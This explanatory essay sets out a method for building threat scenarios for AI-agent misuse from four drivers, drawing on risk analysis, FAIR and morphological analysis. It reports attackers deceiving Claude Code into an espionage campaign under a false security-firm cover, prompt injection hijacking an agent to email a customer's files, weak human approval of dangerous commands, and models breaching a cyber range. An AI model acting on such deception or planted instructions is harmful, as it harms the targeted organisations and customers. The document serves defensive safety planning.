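# Building threat scenarios for the misuse of AI agents from their drivers

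## What a threat scenario is and what a driver is

A threat scenario for an AI agent describes who causes which harm with the agent, by what steps, under what conditions, and which safeguard fails. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a code runner or connected accounts. Developers need threat scenarios before they release an agent to help them decide which safeguards to build and what to test. They usually find scenarios by gathering experts for an open discussion. The alternative is to first identify the conditions that affect whether harm happens, then build scenarios from combinations of them.

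Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and found to be an espionage campaign using its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic had high confidence that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers got the agent to attempt break-ins at roughly thirty companies and government agencies, and a small number succeeded. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the attackers posed as a security firm doing defensive tests and that the agent carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

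Much of this story could have been different without changing how it went. The campaign could have started in March, or the list of targets could have had an airline on it. But if Claude Code had only been able to produce text, the attackers would have got advice and would have had to do the breaking in themselves. What the agent can do is therefore a driver: a condition that varies between situations and changes whether or how harm happens. A level is one of the values that a driver can take. Four drivers will do to begin with:

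- Tool access is what the agent can do, with the levels text only, reading outside content, changing the user's own systems, and acting on outside systems.
- Oversight latency is how soon someone other than the requester can notice an action and stop it: before each action, within minutes, after hours or days, or never.
- User intent is what the person instructing the agent wants, which may be benign, careless, benign but with the agent hijacked by a third party, or malicious.
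- Target hardening is how well the attacked system is defended: weak, ordinary, or hardened and actively monitored.

The campaign had the top level of tool access. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, reports that the operators combined Claude Code agents with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking software to a model. The most plausible level for oversight latency is hours or days, because The Hacker News (2025) reported that some of the intrusions succeeded and that Anthropic has since banned the accounts, so nobody outside the operation was approving each action beforehand. User intent was malicious despite the cover story, since this driver concerns what users want, whatever they claim. Target hardening is the hardest driver to determine. Thirty attempts with few successes would fit a group of well-defended targets with some weak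 ones among them, but also an agent that often fails against ordinary defences.

A configuration is a choice of one level for every driver. For example, "acting on outside systems, after hours or days, malicious, ordinary" fits the campaign fairly well. A fraud against a bank's customers could have the same four levels, so a configuration alone doesn't make a scenario. A scenario is a configuration plus an attack path, which is the series of steps that leads to the harm.

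A state seems to have been behind this campaign, which is a reason to add the attacker's skill or resources as a fifth driver, but later cases have weakened that reason. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported that a novice breached 14 companies while two commercial agents did the legwork. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported that in November 2026 Google announced what it called the first such attack, which the hackers ran with a system named exploit_agent. If the agent supplies the skill, the attacker's own skill matters less. Two cases do not settle this, and a skilled attacker may still do better against a hardened target. Google also found that such tools are faster but less stealthy and leave noisy traces, which is some reason to count active monitoring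 as part of target hardening.

Suppose a developer is about to release a hosted general-purpose agent and wants a set of threat scenarios before then. It has no incidents to study because the agent is not out yet. The agent runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can in principle watch what it does and close accounts. Customers may set it almost any task. It can browse the web, run code, and act in the mail and file-storage accounts that customers connect.

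### Risk as a set of triplets

What the developer wants to know in the end is the risk of releasing the agent. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke such a question into three: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. An answer to all three is a triplet, made up of a scenario sᵢ, its probability pᵢ and a measure of the damage xᵢ. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

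R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They thought the common formula "probability times consequence" was misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For the hosted agent, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 million and a 1 in 10 chance of losing $10,000 both have an expected loss of $1,000, but the developer would guard against them quite differently.

Each line of the list stands for a category. In a nuclear plant, "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each causing slightly different damage. Kaplan and Garrick added in a footnote that the categories should be mutually exclusive. If an event fell into two categories, adding up the probabilities would count it twice.

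Drivers concern the first element, sᵢ. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) use the term scenario building for laying out the causal steps that link a hazard to a harm. They distinguish it from risk estimation, which supplies the likelihoods and severities, and argue that neither is much use alone. They found that published estimates for AI are largely limited to measuring what models can do. A capability is a source of risk, so a capability score can be an input to a risk calculation but not its result. Such analyses also tend to miss how attackers behave and the specific features of their targets, which is a reason to have drivers for both.

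### How people find scenarios, and what they may leave out

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) describes finding scenarios as partly a science and to a large extent an art. In practice, it mostly happens in workshops. According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a small group of experts usually meets with a facilitator, selects the drivers and writes the narratives. The group has time for only a few factors, and it often picks the two it considers most uncertain and combines them into four themes. A typical workshop produces three to five narratives. The experts may dwell on the futures that feel most familiar, or stay close to the first assumption anyone voiced. Scenario planning is meant to counter both habits, but the evidence that it does is mixed.

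Abdelwahed and colleagues were presenting software to automate the job, so they had a reason to criticise workshops. *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018) presented no such software and came to a similar view. Experts on waste repositories also identify the relevant factors in workshops, where many of the methods for drawing out ideas favour consensus over diversity. Further rounds with more experts may therefore add fewer factors than one would hope.

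Work on AI shows the same signs. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) surveyed overviews of catastrophic AI risk and judged their coverage and categories fairly subjective. Touzet and colleagues found the published scenarios helpful but not yet comprehensive, since most deal with a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and do not follow the whole chain from hazard to harm. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that current assessment methods often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions.

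If the developer's team spends a day in discussion and comes up with five scenarios, nobody can then say what the team left out, or whether it dropped a possibility as unimportant or never thought of it. Experiments would have to settle whether experts in discussion also come up with worse or fewer scenarios than a method would.

One criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis of nuclear accidents from 1975, was that the list of possible scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the danger lies in whatever the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because the analysis of every alternative has the same gap. They proposed adding a category, s_{N+1}, where N is the number of scenarios already listed, to cover everything else, and asking what probability it deserves. One piece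 of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in this category has happened yet, since any scenario that had happened would be listed separately.

The strength of that evidence depends on how long people have been watching. If unlisted events occur at a constant rate of φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, the analyst multiplies the prior probability of each possible φ by that factor and rescales. After 100 reactor-years without a surprise, analysts can nearly rule out a rate of one surprise every ten years, for which the factor is about 1 in 22,000. The hosted agent has not been released, so T is zero, the factor is 1 for every φ, and the developer's beliefs do not change. Experience with similar products can help, much as Kaplan and Garrick drew on similar plants, but agents change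 quickly enough that it is unclear how similar last year's product is. Even a well-judged probability for "other" does not help the developer choose which safeguard to build.

### Completeness relative to a description

The theory of scenario structuring is the part of risk analysis that deals with identifying the set of scenarios. Kaplan marked the set of triplets with a subscript c, for "complete", meaning that it contains all the possible scenarios or at least all the important ones. He advised starting with a clear description of S₀, the scenario in which everything goes as planned. Any risk scenario is then a departure from S₀, in which an initiating event sets off a chain of events that leads to an end state. An analyst can work forwards from initiating events, backwards from the end states of interest, or in both directions from somewhere in the middle. Kaplan also recommended a technique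 from a Russian theory of invention, which replaces "what can go wrong?" with "if I wanted to make something go wrong, how could I do it?", the same question an attacker faces in misuse.

Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) pointed out in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* that different methods can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem. Their example was hierarchical holographic modelling, Haimes's method of describing a system from several sides in a diagram of boxes. The conference version, *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2012), treats the diagram as a picture of S₀. Each box contains actions or results that success requires, so it also defines the set of risk scenarios in which at least one of them fails to happen. Together, the sets for all the boxes form a complete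 set of risk scenarios.

The developer could try this with three boxes: the customer asks for something permitted, the agent takes instructions only from the customer, and the agent acts only on systems that the customer has a right to use. If the developer forgot the second box, the scenarios would miss an attack in which a stranger plants an instruction in a web page. An agent reading the page for a customer follows the instruction and emails the customer's files to the stranger from the customer's own account. This violates neither of the remaining boxes, because the request was permitted and the account was the customer's. The set of scenarios would miss the attack despite being complete with respect to the description, because the description itself would be wrong.

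The three boxes also overlap. The 2025 espionage campaign fails the first and the third, so it belongs to two sets, which Kaplan and Garrick's footnote rules out. Drivers avoid this if each driver's levels are mutually exclusive and cover every case, because every situation then falls into exactly one configuration. The grid of all configurations is therefore complete and free of overlap, but only with respect to the drivers in it. A novice and an intelligence service can fall into the same configuration, because none of the four drivers distinguishes them.

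Tosoni and colleagues make a similar distinction for waste repositories. With enough computing power, analysts can work through every combination of the factors they have identified. Identifying every factor is an extremely ambitious goal, which some in that field consider unachievable, and analysts have to rely on accumulated experience to get near it. So the developer can show that it has considered every combination of its four drivers, but it has no comparable way to show that it chose the right drivers.

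A structured method can miss things. Abdelwahed and colleagues ran their software on a model of shipping routes as of 1 January 2021. The scenarios for the Suez Canal included the canal's blockage in March 2021 and the rerouting of container ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the production halts of January 2024. The missed event is perhaps more informative than the two matches, because all three had happened before the paper came out.

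### Misuse, hijacking and accident

Misuse is the deliberate use of an agent to cause harm. Touzet and colleagues reserve the term "threat modelling" for the part of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary, while Chin prefers the broader term "risk modelling" because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. Chin divides risks into intentional and unintentional, which roughly correspond to misuse and accident. This division is too coarse for agents, because the person who instructs the agent may not be the person who wants the harm.

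In the espionage campaign, the user was the attacker, so this is misuse by the user. In the case of the planted instruction, the customer was innocent and a malicious stranger hijacked the agent, meaning that it followed instructions the stranger had planted in content it read. Wisakanto and colleagues list agent compromise and memory poisoning (corrupting what an agent stores for later use) among the failures that autonomy and memory make possible.

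The difference affects which safeguards work. Chin lists customer identity checks among the measures against intentional harm. These checks might have exposed the false security firm, but in a hijacking they would find an honest customer, so the developer needs other measures from the same list, such as stronger security for the model itself.

In an accident, nobody wants the harm. For example, a customer tells the hosted agent to clear out some old files without saying which, and the agent deletes a colleague's work. Strictly speaking, this is not a threat, because there is no adversary. The grid still includes the careless level, partly because the same safeguard may help against both accidents and threats. Requiring confirmation before the agent deletes anything could stop a hijacker as well as a hasty customer.

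The grid also includes benign use for comparison. The developer can change only the user's intent, holding the other three drivers fixed, to see which parts of a scenario depend on malice. A real security firm testing a client's network with the client's consent would have asked Claude Code for many of the same things as the attackers. A safeguard that blocks both may still be worth having, but the developer should know that it also blocks the firm.

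## Choosing the drivers and setting their levels

The developer of the hosted agent cannot prove that it has chosen the right drivers, but it can discard bad candidates. A driver should pass four tests:

1. It varies between real cases. Every customer accepts the same terms of service, so the terms do not distinguish one scenario from another.
2. Changing it changes whether or how harm happens while everything else stays the same.
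3. People can observe it well enough that two of them, given the same records, would usually choose the same level.
4. It does not repeat another driver, so either one can change while the other stays put.

The second test excludes anything that is part of the outcome. Chin describes risks along seven dimensions, including intent, reach (whether the harm spreads beyond the people directly involved) and order (whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier one). Reach and order are worth knowing, but they describe the harm itself, so they cannot be conditions that cause it.

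Two correlated drivers can still pass the fourth test. For example, agents with powerful tools may usually run with little supervision, but a company can give an agent every tool and still have an employee approve each action.

### Where candidates come from

Felson and Cohen (1980), in *Human Ecology and Crime*, applied what they called the routine activity approach to crimes in which the offender comes into direct physical contact with the victim. Such a crime happens only when an offender and a suitable target meet in time and space with no effective guardian present. The approach let them connect opportunities for crime with changes in a community's everyday activities.

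Three of the four drivers correspond to these elements: user intent to the offender, target hardening to the target, and oversight latency to the guardian. The fourth, tool access, replaces the physical meeting. A burglar has to get to the house, whereas someone with an agent needs only a tool that can reach the target's systems. The match between hardening and the target is loose, because a target can be suitable for its value as well as its ease of attack, and hardening covers only the second.

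Security analysts keep value and difficulty apart too. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a model for estimating security losses in money, which The Open Group, a standards body, maintains as a pair of standards. It splits risk into how often losses occur and how large they are. The frequency of losses (LEF) is the frequency of attempts (TEF) multiplied by vulnerability (V), the probability that an attempt succeeds. Vulnerability in turn depends on whether the attacker's capability C exceeds the target's resistance R:

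LEF = TEF × V, where V = P(C > R)

Suppose a bank faces 50 attempts a year and its defences stop 80% of them. V is 0.2, so the bank can expect 10 losses a year. If agents then make the same attackers more capable, and half the attempts get through the unchanged defences, the expected number rises to 25.

Neither criminology nor FAIR describes the agent, so the developer also needs published profiles of agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) characterise agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also defines five levels, from a tool that keeps no memory to a fully autonomous agent.

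Autonomy combines several conditions, and splitting it into tool access and oversight latency lets the developer vary one without the other. In Su and colleagues' scheme, an agent that moves up a level may gain memory, planning and tools at once, so nobody could tell which of them made the difference. An agent that can act on outside systems but waits for a supervisor before every action has no clear place on such a scale. Su and colleagues also compare AI systems on six separate security dimensions, including external impact and control of resources, which are closer to what tool access is meant to capture.

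### Criteria for each level

The names of the levels leave room for disagreement, so each one needs a criterion that someone can check.

| Driver | Level | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool access | Text only | The agent has no tools, and only the requester receives its output |
| | Reading outside content | A tool fetches material that other people wrote, and no tool can change anything |
| | Changing the user's own systems | A tool can edit, delete or run something in the user's own files or accounts |
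| | Acting on outside systems | A tool can send something to, or change something on, a system the user does not control |
| Oversight latency | Before each action | Someone other than the requester has to approve each action, and does refuse some |
| | Within minutes | Someone other than the requester can notice and stop the agent within an hour |
| | After hours or days | Someone other than the requester can do so, but only later, for instance after a daily review of logs |
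| | Never | Nobody else sees what the agent does, or nobody who sees it can stop it |
| User intent | Benign | The user wants no harm and allows the agent only what the task needs |
| | Careless | The user wants no harm but allows the agent more than the task needs |
| | Benign, agent hijacked | The user wants no harm, and the harmful action traces back to instructions a third party planted |
| | Malicious | The user wants the harm; signs include a false identity or no permission from the target's owner |
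| Target hardening | Weak | Known flaws stay open, or default passwords still work |
| | Ordinary | Defenders fix known flaws and control logins, but do not meet the whole standard below |
| | Hardened and actively monitored | Defenders divide up the network, limit what each account can do, and have staff or software that investigates alerts and can shut an intruder out |

Some cases meet more than one criterion, so there must be rules for which one takes priority. For tool access, the most powerful tool that the agent can use decides the level. The hosted agent can therefore be at any of the four levels, depending on what a customer switches on, and letting it send mail puts it at the top level. For intent, malicious comes first, then hijacked, then careless. If a customer gives the agent far too many permissions and it is then hijacked, the case counts as hijacked.

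Intent is the hardest of the four drivers to observe, because a developer sees only what people type and what the agent does. Records made afterwards usually help. If the supposed security firm in the espionage campaign had been genuine, it could have produced its clients' written permission. The problem does not arise before release, because the developer chooses the scenario's intent.

The one-hour limit for oversight is arbitrary, and a developer whose staff review alerts every two hours may want a different one. In a fraud, the target may be a person with no network to defend. Hardening then means anything that could stop the attacker from taking the money after deceiving that person, such as a bank that calls back before making a large payment.

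Active monitoring of the target could also overlap with oversight latency, because the target's security staff may notice the attack and are people other than the requester. To keep the drivers separate, oversight latency covers only people who can stop the agent, such as the developer or the customer's employer, while hardening covers those who can only block the attack at the target.

### Whose oversight counts

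The requester's approval never counts towards oversight latency. In the espionage campaign, the attackers made whatever decisions the agent did not. A log showing human approval at every step would have looked like close supervision, but that approval would not have protected the victims.

Safeguards that the requester can switch off have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A user can still carry out a blocked action by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand. The check may protect honest users well, but it does much less to stop malicious ones. A check that the developer runs and the customer cannot disable does count as oversight.

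It is simpler to leave the customer's approval out of the latency driver and list it in the scenario as a safeguard that may fail. An honest customer would want to stop a hijacked agent, so the approval could arguably be counted in that case. But then the user's intent would have to be settled before anyone could assign a latency level, and the two drivers would no longer be independent.

Human approval of an agent's actions seems to fail often. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic, though most of those prompts are probably for safe commands. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session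 and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The gap between the testers and the automated check is large, even considering that the testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, and that Anthropic was making the case for its check.

A second person can also approve things out of habit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent as more autonomous than its policy states if the human approvals are a formality. It recommends checking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and testing reviewers with proposals that contain deliberate errors. The level "before each action" therefore requires that the reviewer has refused some proposals. A reviewer may have refused none because all of them were sound, and a test with deliberate errors would show whether the reviewer rejects bad ones.

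### How long agents run between interventions

Several groups have measured how long agents work before a person steps in. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code run lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, had a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, used later data from a software vendor's customers and found a median of 1 minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes, though the agents spent some of those 94 minutes waiting for other software. In 83% of those longest runs, a person was active for at most 30% of the time.

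Research agents run for much longer. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five agents each worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours on a first draft without asking for permission or receiving research advice. The agent in *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) ran for over 30 days, and its human supervisors gave it directions about once every three to five days. OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, reported that its heaviest internal users generate more than 60 hours of agent work a day. That total includes many agents working in parallel, so it doesn't show how long any one of them runs on its own.

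The time between interventions thus ranges from seconds to days, which is good evidence that supervision varies between real cases. However, almost all of this evidence is about supervision by the requester, while the driver is about supervision by everyone else. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, is slightly more relevant. Twelve of the agents offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when a user reaches the rate limit. Twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent, but some business platforms only allow stopping every agent or withdrawing the whole deployment, which an administrator who notices one suspicious agent might well hesitate to do.

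The short median also limits what quick oversight can achieve. Somebody who can step in after ten minutes will be too late to stop a run that lasts one minute, but may still cut short a long campaign or undo the damage. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, though most of the sample was ordinary work and an attacker's actions would probably look different.

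### Hardening is relative to capability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks known as cyber ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) gives the results for its hardest range so far, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

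*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the test conditions, which affect what one can conclude. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but it had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. A router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. Most of this made the task easier than attacking a well-run company would be. But AISI thought that a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guiding it could improve the results further. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

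Zero Energy counts as ordinary by the table's criteria because nobody was there to investigate alerts and shut the intruder out. The label is awkward for a network that took experts five months to secure, but it prevents the developer from citing the result as proof that agents defeat hardened and actively monitored targets, which AISI did not test.

The criteria for a hardened target refer only to what the defenders have done. If the criteria depended on whether the target resists attack, Zero Energy would be hardened against GPT-5.6 Sol and weak against GPT-6.2 Astra, even though nobody had changed the network. In FAIR's terms, R stayed the same and C went up. The definition would also be circular, because OpenAI defines its "Critical" level of cyber capability partly by success against hardened targets.

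Tasks that are hard for people may not be equally hard for a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware at four grades of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. If the grades matched what is difficult for the model, it would have solved a larger share of the Medium challenges than of the Hard ones.

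The levels also go out of date. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's range with a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A scenario written that month could reasonably have treated ordinary defences as a serious obstacle to an unaided agent. The developer should record which model it had in mind when it judged what each level of hardening would stop, and judge again when the model changes.

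### What 832 banned accounts suggest

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published by Anthropic in June, has the best available data on which conditions go with dangerous misuse. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and that had enough detail to analyse. The researchers summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

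Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three components: the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. FAIR multiplies its factors, so an attack with no chance of success contributes no risk. They chose addition because they wanted to notice working malware even if they knew of no victim. They use the score to measure how worrying a case is, not to forecast whether an attack will succeed.

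Guru and colleagues removed the attacker's technical skill from the score and found that it correlated only weakly with the remaining score, at 0.28. Skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in that remaining score (0.28 squared). The number of techniques had a similar correlation, 0.27. The novice's 14 break-ins had already suggested leaving the attacker's skill out of the first set of drivers, and these results strengthen that case.

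Accounts that used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. This does not rule out tool access as a driver, because the interface does not determine which tools a user has. Customers can connect their own tools to the programming interface, and somebody in a chat window can copy the model's code and run it by hand. The risk score also includes potential impact, so it can be high even if the agent did nothing. What users asked for mattered more than the interface they used. The 54 accounts that used the model to move from one machine to another inside a network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

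The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored the full 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to orchestration, the software around a model that lets it chain many steps without a person directing each one. The group had built software that let Claude Code carry out an operation from reconnaissance to data theft, making decisions along the way.

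This is suggestive, but it rests largely on one case. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so Guru and colleagues could not correlate orchestration with the score as they did with skill. They also used only one provider's accounts and that provider's own score. The sample excludes attackers whom Anthropic never caught, and if skilled attackers are better at avoiding detection, the true correlation between skill and risk could be stronger than 0.28. Nearly everyone in the sample was malicious, so the study offers little evidence about careless users and none about how often agents are open to hijacking.

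### Whether to add more drivers

Orchestration is the strongest candidate for a fifth driver. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* treats it as a separate scale, from one agent on one thread, through several agents working separately, to a system that takes tasks from a queue and calls for a person only when something fails. It is distinct from tool access, because two customers with identical tools can differ in how much work they chain together. It is also harder to observe. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into a single session, so a provider may see parts of an operation without recognizing that they are connected. The hosted agent can already chain steps by itself, so the driver's level would depend on whether a customer builds something larger on top of it.

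Model capability changes the outcome, as Zero Energy showed, but it hardly varies for a developer releasing one agent with one model. It therefore works better as an assumption stated at the top of every scenario. Attackers can also use other models. AISI found in 2025 that models anyone can download lagged the best ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. It later measured smaller gaps, but did not predict whether downloadable models would match the most recent jumps in capability. If a similar model is available without safeguards, blocking a customer may delay an attack more than prevent it.

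The access route is how someone gets access to the agent, such as through a verified business account, a new anonymous account or a stolen one. It can change which safeguards apply. For example, OpenAI has its models refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that it considers higher risk. A developer can often observe the route, but it mostly affects how an attacker gets started, so it can go into the attack path, where a stolen account and a false identity would be different first steps.

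Scale is growing. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Scale matters most in combination with latency, the time before someone stops the agents. If n agents each take r harmful actions a minute for L minutes, they take n × r × L actions in total. One agent that sends three fraudulent messages a minute for half an hour sends 90, and twenty such agents send 1,800. The steps of the fraud are the same in both cases, so scale can usually be included in the estimate of damage rather than treated as a driver. It would be worth making a driver if the number of agents made a new kind of attack possible, such as overwhelming the staff who review alerts.

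However, adding all four of these drivers, with three levels each, would multiply the grid's 192 configurations by 81. People would have to check far more combinations and could give each one less attention, and many of the new combinations would call for the same safeguards as the old ones. The developer can start with the original four drivers, state the model's capability as an assumption and record orchestration in every attack path. If documented incidents then keep differing in ways that the original four don't capture, the developer should add orchestration first.

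## Combining the drivers and choosing sixteen scenarios

Tool access, oversight latency and user intent have four levels each and target hardening has three, so the developer's grid has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 192 configurations. Some of them cannot occur, and the rest are too many to turn into full scenarios, because working out the attack paths at a day each would take most of a year. Morphological analysis lists every combination of levels and strikes out those that contain an impossible pair. A technique from software testing can then select a small set of the remaining configurations that still includes every possible pair of levels.

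### From telescopes to defence planning

Fritz Zwicky, an astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed morphological analysis in the 1940s. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis*, describe an early exercise in which Zwicky set out to find every possible type of telescope. He listed the features in which telescopes can differ, such as the recording device and what the optics do to the light, and the possible values of each. Each combination of one value per feature defined a type of telescope, whether or not anyone had built it. In 1962 he did the same for propulsion systems, with six features and 576 combinations. The analyst has to throw out impossible combinations while staying open to strange ones that nobody has imagined, and these two attitudes are hard to combine.

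Researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency began working on a similar method in the early 1990s and at first thought it was new. Ritchey (2009), in *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis*, reports that the agency had software for it by 1995 and later carried out more than 40 projects for Swedish defence authorities. Many of these projects produced scenarios for checking which forces or weapons could handle which situations, much as the developer wants to check its safeguards.

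Ritchey complained that scenario development in general seldom leaves an audit trail, meaning a record of how the analysts chose the factors and related them to each other. A grid with written reasons provides that record, which the developer's day of open discussion would not. Ritchey is a consultant who runs such projects, so his account of their usefulness is not independent. Outsiders also could not check the Swedish audit trails, because the detailed judgements were still restricted when he wrote.

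### Judging 84 pairs

The step that removes configurations is called cross-consistency assessment. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) sets out how it works. The analysts take one level from each of two drivers and ask whether both can hold at once. If they cannot, every configuration that contains the pair goes. If driver i has vᵢ levels and there are N drivers, then:

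configurations = v₁ × v₂ × … × v_N

pairs = the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every two different drivers i and j

The three drivers with four levels form 3 × 16 = 48 pairs of levels with each other. Each also forms 4 × 3 = 12 pairs with target hardening, which adds 36 for a total of 84. Judging 84 pairs instead of 192 configurations reduces the work modestly, but the reduction grows quickly as the grid grows. Adding two drivers with three levels each would raise the number of configurations from 192 to 1,728, but the number of pairs only from 84 to 183. A grid in *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) with seven drivers of six levels has 279,936 configurations and, by the same calculation, 756 pairs.

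Ritchey distinguishes three kinds of inconsistency:

- A logical inconsistency follows from the meaning of the words. A Swedish study of bomb shelters had one policy of building only in the largest cities and another of giving everybody the same quality of shelter, which contradict each other wherever the bombs fall.
- An empirical inconsistency depends on what people know about the world. Nobody can yet prevent an earthquake, so a strategy of preventing the hazard does not go with that hazard.
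- A normative inconsistency is possible but undesirable. Swedish fire chiefs pointed out that every rescue service could have specialised equipment without the training to use it, and that supplying it that way would be bad policy.

Two of the developer's 84 pairs are logical contradictions. A text-only agent takes no actions, so nobody can approve each action beforehand. It also reads no outside content, so a stranger cannot hijack it with planted instructions. Each pair occurs in 12 configurations, and 3 configurations contain both, so ruling out the two pairs removes 12 + 12 − 3 = 21 configurations and leaves 171.

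The second contradiction needs a tighter criterion than the developer started with. A customer could copy a stranger's email into the chat, and an instruction hidden in the email would reach the agent without any tool. The developer can count pasted material from third parties as outside content, which moves the case up to the second level of tool access. The pair of careless user and text-only agent is also in doubt, because the customer has no permissions to be careless with. It can stay if "allows the agent more than the task needs" includes information, since a customer can still paste in far more confidential material than the task needs. Ritchey expects repairs like these, and calls the assessment a "garbage detector" because people notice that a concept is vague once they have to compare it with another one.

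A team can also go wrong by judging the outcome instead of the pair. An agent can be hijacked even when a reviewer approves each of its actions, so that pair is possible, but a team might strike it out because it expects the reviewer to catch the agent. The team can work out whether the reviewer notices when it writes the scenario, and the developer needs the scenarios in which the reviewer doesn't.

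Normative constraints should not be used to remove configurations from a grid of threats. The developer may consider it unacceptable for an agent to act on outside systems when nobody else can stop it, but that is a reason to examine the 12 configurations with that pair of conditions rather than delete them. Ritchey makes better use of such judgements by flagging the pair as a decision for senior managers. They could decide that the product will never run this way, but the configurations would stay in the grid until the engineers had made sure of it.

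The developer's grid keeps 89% of its configurations after cross-consistency assessment, while Ritchey finds that most grids keep between 1 and 10%. It keeps so many because the developer chose drivers that can change independently of each other, and such drivers form few impossible pairs. Ritchey sees nothing wrong with this in itself, and says that scenario models of the distant future often keep most of their configurations because people can rule out so little. But the assessment will not leave the developer with a workable number of configurations.

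### What pairs miss

A configuration can be impossible even though every pair in it is possible. In a bachelor's thesis, *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling* (2015), Kempf planned a holiday with six factors and 16,200 configurations. Kempf judged 397 pairs and rejected 43 as inconsistent, which left 4,641 configurations. One of these was a stay of one to two weeks in an all-inclusive hotel for less than €500. A weekend in such a hotel might cost that little, and so might ten days in a tent, but ten days in the hotel would not. Kempf then picked out the groups of three factors that seemed likely to interact, judged 678 triples and rejected 144. That left 1,786 configurations, so well over half of those that passed the pairwise check were inconsistent.

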